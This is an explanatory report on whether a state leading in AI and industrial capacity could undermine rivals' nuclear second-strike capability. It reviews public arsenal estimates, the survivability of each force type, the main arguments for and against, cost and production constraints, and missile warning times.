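# Could a lead in AI and industry undermine other states' nuclear deterrence through new delivery methods?

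## What does nuclear deterrence depend on, and what would it mean to undermine it?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack once the missiles are launched, so each relies on its enemies' expectation of retaliation. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a state with much better AI and far greater industrial output than its rivals could remove that expectation, partly by delivering weapons in ways the rivals could neither detect nor stop, but many nuclear strategists doubt this.

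Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the stakes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes long conversations about global risks. They argue that as long as deterrence holds, even a state with an enormous lead in AI must limit what it does to a nuclear-armed rival. If AI broke deterrence, that state could coerce the others with little to fear.

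### The second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating nuclear attack of its own.

If two states each keep 500 warheads at a single base, whichever fires first destroys the other's whole force. In a crisis, both have a strong reason to fire, and each knows the other does too. If they instead scatter and hide the same number of weapons so that 50 on each side would survive any attack, an attacker must expect to lose dozens of cities, and a state that fears attack can wait because it could still retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, uses the term "strategic stability" for this condition, in which neither side feels pressure to strike pre-emptively and war comes only if somebody deliberately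 chooses it.

Once both sides can retaliate, ordinary measures of power count for less. Winter-Levy, following the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, describes a shift from a balance of power to a balance of nerves, in which the side that cares more about the outcome and will run more risk tends to prevail. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia regards as vital. Deterrence is strongest when a state's territory or the survival of its government is at stake. It is much weaker for lesser interests, because a threat of nuclear war over them is hard to believe.

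### The nine arsenals

The most detailed public count is in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

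| State | Usable warheads | Of these, deployed | Land-based missile launchers | Submarine missile launchers | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 | 208 | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | 280 | 65 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 775 | 72 | 20 |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 64 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 64 | none |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 | 16 | 48 |
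| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 | none yet | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 | about 20 (uncertain) | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | number unknown | none operational | none listed |

The American and Russian counts here include only long-range launchers and aircraft. Russia also has about 1,800 warheads for shorter-range weapons, all in storage. China's 775 launchers include 300 for the DF-26, a medium-to-long-range missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Only about a third of those 300 launchers have a nuclear role.

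These figures are all estimates, and estimating has become harder since New START, the last treaty that obliged Washington and Moscow to declare their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running tally, gives the same overall totals for 2026, though its headline figure of 3,912 deployed warheads leaves out about 100 American bombs at European bases. The commander of US nuclear forces says Russia has 4,600 warheads, about 200 more than SIPRI estimates. A gap of that size matters little for a second strike, which depends on how many weapons might survive an attack, and therefore on where they are.

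### How each part of a force survives

A silo is a fixed underground shaft whose location rivals know. Hardening protects the missile against a near miss, but an accurate warhead can still destroy it. Silos help a deterrent survive mainly because an attacker has to hit so many of them. That protection weakened when states learned to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Kristensen and Korda note that a single such missile can threaten up to ten silos, so the attacker may destroy more missiles than it uses.

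A state can also avoid losing its silo-based missiles to a first strike by firing them when its sensors report an attack, before anything lands. This policy is called launch on warning. Long-range missiles take just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so the state must decide within that time. Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, and China is building a similar system. The danger is that a state could launch in response to a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

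Mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry and fire a ballistic missile, survive by hiding and moving. Crews can hide them in tunnels, under bridges or under netting, and drive them in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. Knowing where a launcher was an hour ago may therefore be of little use to an attacker. Russia and China rely on mobile launchers. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy attributes to politics, since Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways.

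Strategists generally consider missile submarines the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, because they are small and quiet, the ocean is vast, and seawater blocks radar. But only submarines on patrol have this protection. Britain has four and keeps one at sea with about 40 warheads. The others are in port or being overhauled, where an enemy can easily find them. Britain has no silos, mobile launchers or nuclear bombers, so after a surprise attack it might have only that one submarine left to retaliate with. Delays in refitting its aging submarines have also lengthened patrols, from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 in recent years.

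Bombers are the most exposed on the ground. They survive by taking off before an attack arrives or by dispersing to more airfields, and both require warning. Their advantage over missiles is that a leader can send them up as a precaution and call them back. In 2025 Ukraine struck Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into the country, and Kristensen and Korda are now unsure how many of Russia's bombers still work.

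States combine these parts differently. Of roughly 1,370 American warheads on ballistic missiles, about 970 are on submarines, so the loss of every silo would leave most of them intact. Russia has more on land, about 890 of some 1,600. France depends mainly on its submarines but also has nuclear-armed aircraft. India is moving towards a full set of land, sea and air forces, while Pakistan and North Korea still have no operational missile submarines. Most states with smaller arsenals keep nearly all their warheads in storage, separate from the missiles. That lowers the risk of accidental or unauthorised use, but it makes retaliation depend on the depots surviving and on having time to fit the warheads to the missiles.

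These weapons are useless without an order to fire. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, command posts, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a reply. In the United States it comprises more than 150 systems. States protect theirs through duplication, with buried bunkers, airborne command posts and several independent channels to the forces, because an enemy that disabled the whole system could prevent retaliation without finding every submarine.

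### Routes to removing a second strike

Lalwani sorts the ways of eliminating a rival's second strike into three types. An attacker could destroy the weapons before their owner uses them, which strategists call a disarming or "splendid" first strike. It could disable command and control so that no order reaches the surviving weapons. Or it could shoot down the missiles after launch.

Aiming at an enemy's forces instead of its cities, known as counterforce, is an old strategy. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official writing in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026), describes decades of American plans to target nuclear forces, command centres, conventional armies and war industry. Schneider is arguing for a larger US arsenal, but on this point he quotes a retired American admiral. The new claim in the AI argument is that such attacks could one day succeed completely.

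The three routes multiply one another, and a rough formula shows how. Let *N* be the number of warheads ready to fire, *s* the share that survives the attack, *c* the share of the survivors whose crews receive a valid order, and *p* the share of those launched that gets past the defences. The number that lands is then

*N × s × c × p*.

Russia has roughly 1,600 warheads on ballistic missiles. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of them, every surviving crew received its launch order, and defences better than any country has today stopped half of the warheads launched, about 80 would still land. To bring the expected number below one, destroying missiles, blocking launch orders and intercepting warheads would together have to stop more than 99.9 per cent of the original 1,600.

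Warheads survive or are destroyed in groups, not independently as this arithmetic assumes. A typical American submarine carries 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, so an attacker that missed one submarine would face 80 to 100 warheads. A break in communications could also affect many warheads at once. It might stop a whole fleet from firing, or it might stop none of it because the crews had instructions for that case. For Britain, one submarine's warheads make up nearly the entire second strike. An attacker therefore has fewer targets to find when facing a small force, but it can still lose dozens of cities if it misses one.

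A state with a large lead in AI might also coerce a rival without targeting its nuclear arsenal. It could use economic pressure, propaganda, cyberattacks or conventional weapons, always staying below the point at which nuclear retaliation becomes credible. Winter-Levy thinks this is possible but finds the record so far unimpressive. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success in coercing it.

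Military force below the nuclear threshold has a more mixed record than economic pressure. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. So the ability to launch a second strike does not prevent every attack, even on bases connected with the deterrent. It is harder to say whether a much stronger state could dominate a rival through a series of such limited gains, because at some point the rival would see its survival at stake, and its nuclear threat would then be most credible.

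### Degrees of success

People who say that AI could "undermine" deterrence may mean quite different things. In the strictest sense, undermining deterrence means that the attacker suffers no retaliation at all. Only this would free a leader to treat a nuclear-armed rival as if it had no nuclear weapons. The 99.9 per cent figure above refers to this standard.

A weaker result is that the rival still retaliates but does less harm. An attacker might lose two cities instead of twenty. Strategists disagree about whether to pursue such a reduction, a policy known as damage limitation. The rival could still do terrible damage, so it keeps much of its power to deter.

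A rival could also lose confidence in its nuclear forces even if they remain intact. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this confidence as what governs a state's behaviour. A state that is sure of its second strike has little reason to take risks with automation in its nuclear forces, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders may adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire. The article presents this as theory because states have put too little modern AI into nuclear systems to test it properly, but it fits the long-standing practice of keeping silo missiles ready for quick launch. Such doubt might make a rival more willing to give way in a dispute, but it would also make that rival more likely to fire by mistake.

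A state may also feel secure when an enemy has located most of its launchers. The attacker decides whether to strike, and the victim decides how to prepare, based on beliefs that may be wrong.

### New delivery methods can serve either side

A delivery method is whatever carries a weapon to its target, such as a missile, aircraft, drone or underwater vehicle. A weapon that nobody can stop often helps the victim of an attack more than the aggressor. To disarm the victim, a first strike has to reach every silo, launcher, bomber and submarine at nearly the same time, before the victim can react. Retaliation can succeed even if it arrives late, and it only has to reach something the attacker cannot bear to lose.

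Russia's newer weapons show the difference between being able to retaliate and being able to disarm a rival. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered, uncrewed torpedo that Russia says it tested in October 2025. The following month, Russia launched a submarine designed to carry it. Outside analysts have disputed how far along the weapon is. If it works as Moscow claims, it could travel thousands of miles under the sea and threaten a coastal city even in a country with perfect missile defences, but it could not hit a mobile launcher a thousand miles inland. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, flew for about 15 hours in a test that same October, according to Russia. Such a long flight matters little for retaliation, but an attacker trying to disarm a rival with these missiles would need them to go undetected the whole way.

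Other inventions can help both a state that is retaliating and one that strikes first. Putting several warheads on one missile helps a victim saturate defences, but it also helps an attacker destroy silos. Submarines give their owner a secure reserve, but Kristensen and Korda point out that modern missiles fired from close to an enemy's coast arrive much sooner than missiles launched from another continent. In 2021 China tested a system that may be a forerunner of weapons that enter low orbit and come down from a direction where the target's early-warning sensors are weak. Such a weapon would go round missile defences in retaliation, but in a first strike it could also take away the minutes the target needs to launch its silo missiles and get its bombers off the ground. It would not help the attacker find a submarine already at sea.

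## How are better AI and greater industrial capacity supposed to overcome a nuclear deterrent?

No state can afford to build everything it would need to disarm a large nuclear power. People who think AI could change this expect it to speed up the design of military systems and cut the cost of making them. A state far ahead in AI and industry could then deploy all the systems it needed before its rivals had worked out how to counter them.

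### The argument in five premises

Writers put the argument in different ways, but most versions depend on the same five claims.

1. AI takes over most of the intellectual work of weapons research, so the leader advances much faster than its rivals. Measurements of how far AI speeds up research bear on this, as does the amount of physical testing that weapons need.
2. Industry turns the new designs into hardware in very large numbers. The evidence here concerns production costs, factories, materials and energy.
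3. The lead lasts longer than rivals need to adapt. That depends on how early they notice the danger and how quickly they can add launchers, decoys or other means of retaliation.
4. Physics permits the systems that the attack requires. Research on detecting submarines, tracking mobile launchers and intercepting missiles is the main evidence.
5. The leader trusts those systems enough to rely on them. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so the best guide is how governments behaved when they believed they had, or faced, a first-strike advantage.

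All five premises have to hold for the leader to attack without suffering retaliation, so a reader can find each one plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all five at about 17 per cent. That estimate should be higher, because the premises are not independent. An AI good enough to make the first one true would probably help with the others.

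A leading state that just wants to threaten its rival only has to make the rival believe that the systems work, which may or may not be easier than making them work.

### Who has made the argument

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, credits Leopold Aschenbrenner with much of the idea's popularity in AI policy. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in 2024.

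In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work, would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. He expects that better sensors would locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines to find and sabotage the nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

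Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, which he reads as a contest between armies some 20 to 30 years apart in technology. The American-led coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to open an equally wide gap. The war shows that technology can decide a conventional battle between armies of similar size, but it is a poor guide to a disarming strike, because the coalition could easily absorb the loss of 31 tanks, whereas each nuclear warhead an attacker missed could destroy a city. His other example, an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles, has the same weakness, since the same interception rate against Russia's 1,600 or so missile warheads would let about 16 through.

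Aschenbrenner also mentions nuclear weapons with "new delivery mechanisms that are undetectable", in a passage about how destructive future arsenals might become. He qualifies the idea with "perhaps" and doesn't explain how such delivery would work. His account of how a leader would disarm its rival relies instead on finding the rival's weapons and on swarms of small drones.

The following year the idea gained more prominent backers: the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google) and Alexandr Wang (of Scale AI). Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), uses the word "superweapons" for feasible technical advances that would call nuclear deterrence into question. In a commentary on the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks is more guarded than Aschenbrenner. He thinks control of superintelligence might bring a monopoly on world power, but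 probably only if its holder undermined mutual assured destruction, which he calls "a high bar". His policy argument doesn't require a working superweapon, though. He argues that rivals would sabotage a leading AI project before it went too far, and the fear of a superweapon might be enough to make them do so.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a large American research organisation, have written about "wonder weapons". Mitre (2025) presented their view to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. His example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. The example uses the language of nuclear strategy but does not show how a state could overcome a nuclear arsenal. Mitre also told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing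 it first. This counts against the idea that a laboratory breakthrough would be decisive on its own.

Pimpale (2026) works out the argument in far more practical detail in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which lists six things an attacker must achieve at the same time.

| What the attacker must do | Why it has been so hard | What Pimpale thinks a leader in AI could do |
|---|---|---|
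| Suppress launch on warning | The victim can fire before anything lands | Use faster-arriving weapons, or confuse and delay the warning system |
| Find and destroy submarines | The attacker must track every boat at sea and sink them all within minutes | Search with many radar and laser satellites, then follow with underwater drones |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They disperse and hide when a state raises its alert | Search with the same radar satellites |
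| Destroy all silos | Hardened silos require almost a direct hit | Build faster and more accurate missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop | Keep tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Use accurate, low-yield weapons, with deaths in the tens of thousands |

The taboo is the general revulsion against using nuclear weapons, so this requirement concerns a government's willingness to strike more than its ability. Lower casualties might weaken the revulsion, but a leader would still be ordering hundreds of nuclear explosions on another country. The other five requirements are technical, and Pimpale thinks none has ever been physically impossible to meet. He argues that the cost of meeting all five at the necessary scale has protected deterrence.

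Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI that can do most programming and almost all routine office work, but not superintelligence. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt such a strike, and that either would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Aschenbrenner's case is hard to test because it depends partly on inventions that nobody can yet describe. Pimpale's relies on satellites, missiles and interceptors that engineers broadly understand becoming much cheaper, so his cost assumptions can at least be compared with current costs.

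### How far had AI sped up research by 2026?

AI has made its clearest progress in software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports that the strongest model METR had tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tests unreliable beyond that length. Pimpale gives a lower figure, about an hour, because he uses the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent threshold is more relevant to military projects, which would probably need an even higher one.

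AI was further behind at designing hardware. Pimpale describes the models of 2026 as strong in coding and mathematics but poor at interpreting images and reasoning about physical objects. He attributes this to a lack of training data, since people seldom write down how everyday objects behave, and he expects AI companies to buy or commission the data once that is worthwhile. He also notes that improvements in one field have tended to come with improvements in others. This is a reason to expect progress in mechanical engineering, but not evidence that AI can already run a missile programme.

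There is little evidence on how much AI speeds up science as a whole. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues wrote *AI and International Security* (2026) for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in finding a large effect. They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would enter service facing sensors that its designers had not expected within its lifetime. As for what has actually happened, they find the case for acceleration growing stronger but say there are "very few measurements" and no sound way to project them forward. Their discussion of science gives no figure for the speed-up so far.

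The cited experts disagree about whether AI will speed up or slow down science, and by how much. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow a science down by making good predictions from a wrong theory, which would let researchers keep that theory longer.

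Experiments limit the speed-up even if the AI is excellent. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and *k* the factor by which it does so. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

*1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)*.

If analysis and design take 80 per cent of a project's time and AI does them ten times faster, the project finishes about 3.6 times sooner. Even if AI does them instantly, the project finishes only five times sooner, because building, testing and waiting for results still take the other 20 per cent. A project can finish ten times sooner only if those steps originally took no more than a tenth of its time.

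Good simulations can reduce the number of tests needed. But the systems in Pimpale's table must work together the first time they are used, against an enemy trying to defeat them. A government would presumably want more testing than usual before it relied on them to protect its cities.

### What industry adds

A few routes to disarming a rival might need little industry. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's armed forces through hacking, before they were in wide use. Most of the other routes need a great deal of hardware. To find submarines, for example, an attacker would have to build thousands of underwater sensors and spread them across the sea, even if the design were excellent. Better design and greater output can substitute for each other up to a point. If engineers double the distance at which a sensor works, the attacker needs only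 a quarter as many to watch the same area, but no design would let a single sensor do the job.

An attacker can also make up for unreliable weapons by using more of them. If it fires one warhead at each of the 400 American silos, and each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, about 40 missiles survive. Two warheads per silo would leave about 4, and three would leave roughly a one-in-three chance that any survive. The attacker would then have made retaliation uncertain without improving its weapons, but it would have used 1,200 warheads. This assumes that warheads fail independently. If they all share a guidance flaw, the second and third shots may miss as well, and building more warheads will not help.

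Finally, if the leading state has spare factories, it can respond when its rival adds launchers or changes its methods. Without spare factories, it may have a better design but be unable to deploy it for years.

One country could lead in AI and another in industry, because a country that is good at inventing weapons may not be able to produce enough of them. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes the shrinking American margin over China to the inability of American and allied industry to produce advanced weapons fast enough and in sufficient numbers, rather than to a failure of innovation.

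Armed forces must also learn to use what factories produce. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a person sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut.

### The price of an interceptor

Pimpale makes the economic part of the argument with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. The defender here is the state that wants to strike first and is protecting itself from retaliation. In Pimpale's example, its rival can add a missile for $1 million, and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender has to outspend the rival ten to one, so it loses the arms race. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only ten cents for each dollar the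 rival spends, and the rival can no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles.

The figures are illustrative, but they rest on some large assumptions. They make the interceptor 100 times cheaper, while the same article forecasts only that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. At a tenth of its old price, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the two sides would break even. Pimpale's longer study uses the less precise phrase "orders of magnitude".

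The example also allows one interceptor for each missile. If the defender needs *n* interceptors to be confident of stopping one, the ratio becomes

*n × price of an interceptor ÷ price of a missile*.

If the defender needs ten interceptors per missile, even the $100,000 interceptors together cost as much as the missile. A rival whose missiles are losing value will also spend its money on something else, such as decoys, if those cost less to build than to counter. Pimpale holds the rival's costs constant because the rival lacks the leader's AI, but in his longer study he expects Russia to use freely available models a few years behind the best. If those models eventually made Russian missiles ten times cheaper too, each missile would cost $100,000, the same as a single interceptor.

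To assess whether AI could make interceptors that much cheaper, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up between 28 and 48 per cent of their spending, overheads such as sales, finance and legal work made up 21 or 22 per cent, and the direct cost of what they sold made up the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. He regards the overheads as almost entirely cognitive labour, and research and development as mostly cognitive labour. The direct costs include engineers' time as well as technicians' work, materials and purchased parts.

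The table below shows what those shares imply if AI eliminated all research and overhead costs. This assumption overstates what AI could save, because the research budgets also paid for propellant, test facilities and hardware.

| | Company spending more on research | Company spending more on production |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 48% | 28% |
| Overheads | about 21% | about 21% |
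| Direct cost of products and launches | 31% | 51% |
| Fall in total cost if research and overheads were free | about 3 times | about 2 times |
| Further cut in direct costs needed to become 10 times cheaper | 68% | 80% |
| Further cut in direct costs needed to become 100 times cheaper | 97% | 98% |

The accounts therefore support a twofold or threefold saving much better than a tenfold one. For a larger saving, AI would have to cut the direct costs, and some of those look out of its reach. Welding, assembly, metal, propellant and test-stand time are not cognitive work, unlike software, design analysis, contracts, compliance paperwork and production planning. Pimpale says his forecast does not require progress in robotics, but without it the last two rows of the table are hard to satisfy.

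He reasonably replies that the price of a purchased part includes the supplier's cognitive labour. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though the camera sensor, housing and electronics inside may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and qualification testing, spread over very few units. If the same is true throughout the supply chain, AI could reduce direct costs a good deal.

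But much of that expense comes from low volume, and a buyer ordering tens of thousands of interceptors would avoid that part even without AI. A $500 million development programme adds $5 million to the price of each unit if the customer buys 100, but $50,000 if the customer buys 10,000. At the higher volume, most of the remaining cost is materials, machining and assembly. Savings from AI and savings from mass production therefore overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. A launch company developing new rockets is also an imperfect model for a factory producing a finished design in bulk, because research is a smaller share of the factory's costs.

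Pimpale supports his case with a 2021 measure of how exposed different industries are to AI, in which aerospace manufacturing ranks in the 70th percentile. The measure reflects the jobs people do in an industry but is a poor guide to the price of what it makes. Real estate has about the same score, and few people expect AI to make houses ten times cheaper. His point about military work is better. Defence companies pay extra for documentation and security-cleared staff, and AI might save them more of these costs than it would save an ordinary manufacturer.

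A rich enough state can also accept an unfavorable cost ratio. The United States, whose economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, could spend ten dollars for every dollar Russia spends and still give up a smaller share of its income. Cost alone may therefore not protect a state from a rival that can outproduce it many times over.

### Factories that build factories

Some writers expect AI to widen that gap enormously. Aschenbrenner thinks that once robots can do physical work, economies might grow by tens of per cent a year. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would be nearly 14 times larger after ten years, while a rival growing at 3 per cent would be about a third larger. He imagines the leader using its extra output to make millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

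In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe three stages in which AI could expand industrial capacity. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it better, and physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and automated factories make the robots and equipment for more automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

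The second stage matters most here because it would supply the physical labour missing from Pimpale's account of costs, but it starts slowly. If automated factories begin with 1 per cent of a country's industrial output and their output doubles every year, they reach 4 per cent of the original total after two years and 32 per cent after five. They need nearly seven years to match the country's original output, and three more years bring the total to about ten times the original. A leader hoping to disarm its rivals within two to five years would have to start with a large base of robots, double output faster than once a year, or get most of its extra production from the first stage.

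Factory output can keep doubling only if the supply of everything the factories use doubles too. A robot needs motors, chips, copper and electricity, and if the supply of one of them grows by 10 per cent a year, robot production will slow towards that rate unless engineers find a substitute. Mines and power stations take years to build, partly for physical reasons and partly because governments regulate them. Aschenbrenner himself complains that American power projects can spend a decade on environmental review and permits. A government that believed its survival was at stake could waive many of the rules, but finding ore and pouring concrete would still take time.

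The leader would also have to choose between growth and armament, because a factory making robots for the next factory is not making interceptors. Reinvesting everything would give it a huge economy later but few new weapons now, while diverting half its output to weapons would slow its industrial growth. Rivals could also see the new factories, mines and power lines from orbit.

History makes rapid change look unlikely but doesn't rule it out. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in observing that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, because people had to reorganise their work around them. Davidson and Hadshar would have to argue that AI can do the reorganising itself. No economy has yet had AI that could do this, so the past is weak evidence about how fast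 such an economy would change. It is stronger evidence about the early years, when human institutions would still control most land, power and capital.

### Why critics expect the deterrent to hold

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib respond to Aschenbrenner in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.) Goldstein and Salib accept that he could be right, but they doubt it because nuclear arsenals are crude. The first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment, and a missile can fly with 1950s technology. The weapons are not on a network, so hackers cannot reach them directly. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate it, and the second most common is to assume that it can do anything.

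A weapon's simplicity protects it from hacking far better than from being found and hit. Goldstein and Salib also concede that AI might attack the systems that carry launch orders, which are much more complicated than the warheads. Their argument is stronger for submarines, because seawater limits how far usable engine noise travels, and no AI can recover information that never reached its sensors.

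They expect threatened governments to respond, for instance by giving more people authority to launch or by setting missiles to fire automatically. Those measures might preserve deterrence while increasing the risk of accidental war.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani put more weight on how complete the attack must be. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that even a great improvement in tracking submarines would not be enough, because the other side will meanwhile be jamming signals and deploying decoys, often using the same advances in AI. Rehman agrees that AI may help those who hide as much as those who search. He imagines fake images spliced into satellite feeds and underwater drones that imitate missile submarines, and he expects any decisive lead to be brief and hard for its holder to recognise.

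Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts he would simply accept the claim. The system's record in exercises could persuade him that it is good, but it is difficult to see what could persuade him that it has missed nothing, since a submarine that nobody has detected would not be recorded as an error.

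Much of this depends on rivals having time to respond, and Lalwani says a "fast-takeoff scenario", in which AI improves dramatically within a very short period, could change the calculation. The two sides may differ most on this point. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, argues that deterrence has survived partly because new weapons arrived gradually. It says the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike if it had had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. By the time such missiles were mature, both countries had dispersed their forces. The essay doubts that even an attacker with a large technological lead could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces. It still concludes that nuclear weapons will only give a state more time, and that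 a state without advanced AI of its own would be unable to use that time.

Pimpale likewise expects the leader to stay ahead, because with better AI it can overcome each countermeasure faster than the rival can devise another. That is plausible for software and designs, but less so when the countermeasure is a tunnel or a dummy launcher, which Pimpale admits a rival can build relatively quickly. The leader might use AI to design a better satellite in a week, but people or robots would still have to build and launch hundreds of them before the leader could search for the rival's truck-mounted launchers again.

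## Could weapons be delivered without being detected or stopped, and would that disarm a rival?

A weapon that nobody could block would add little to a first strike, because no existing defence can stop a large missile attack. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on hypersonic weapons cites a 2022 Pentagon review under which the United States relied on the threat of retaliation, not interceptors, to deal with Russia's long-range missiles.

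An undetectable weapon would matter more, because it could defeat launch on warning. A victim that learned of the attack from the first explosions could lose its silo missiles and bombers before any left the ground. A detectable weapon could do the same if it arrived before the victim could recognise the attack, decide what to do and fire.

Even with weapons that no one could detect or stop, an attacker would still have to find submarines on patrol and mobile launchers that have left their garrisons. Surprise mainly threatens weapons in silos and depots and at airfields, garrisons and ports, because the attacker already knows where they are.

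### How states detect an attack

Infrared satellites give the earliest warning of a missile attack by detecting the hot exhaust of a rising missile against the cooler Earth. U.S. Strategic Command says American satellites have done this since the early 1970s. The exhaust also helps analysts identify the missile, according to The Star's *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), and ground radars then help establish its course. Radar alone gives much less notice, because the Earth's curvature hides a warhead until it rises above the horizon. *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994) puts radar warning of an intercontinental missile at about 10 minutes, a third of its flight time.

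Some countries have better warning than others. Pimpale thinks Russia's system is in fairly good shape, with six of ten planned satellites in orbit and full radar coverage. But the physicist Theodore Postol (2022) argues that Russia has given up on using these satellites to watch for launches worldwide. He estimates that its leaders would get only seven or eight minutes of radar warning of missiles from American submarines, and that American leaders have three or four times as long. Both could be right, because Postol is assessing what the equipment can observe rather than how much of it there is. China has built large warning radars and launched what are probably early-warning satellites.

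The time available also depends on where the missile starts and how it flies. A missile on a depressed trajectory flies lower and travels a shorter distance than one on the usual high arc. In the table below, the first two flight times come from the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), an American advocacy group, and the last two from Pimpale. The final column subtracts two minutes for launching American silo missiles, a figure from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*.

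| Attack | Launch to impact | Time left to detect it, assess it and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile between Russia and the United States | about 30 minutes | about 28 minutes |
| Submarine missile | as little as 10 to 15 minutes | 8 to 13 minutes |
| Submarine missile on a flattened path, target 2,000 km away | about 10 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| Submarine missile on a flattened path, target near the coast | under 5 minutes | under 3 minutes |

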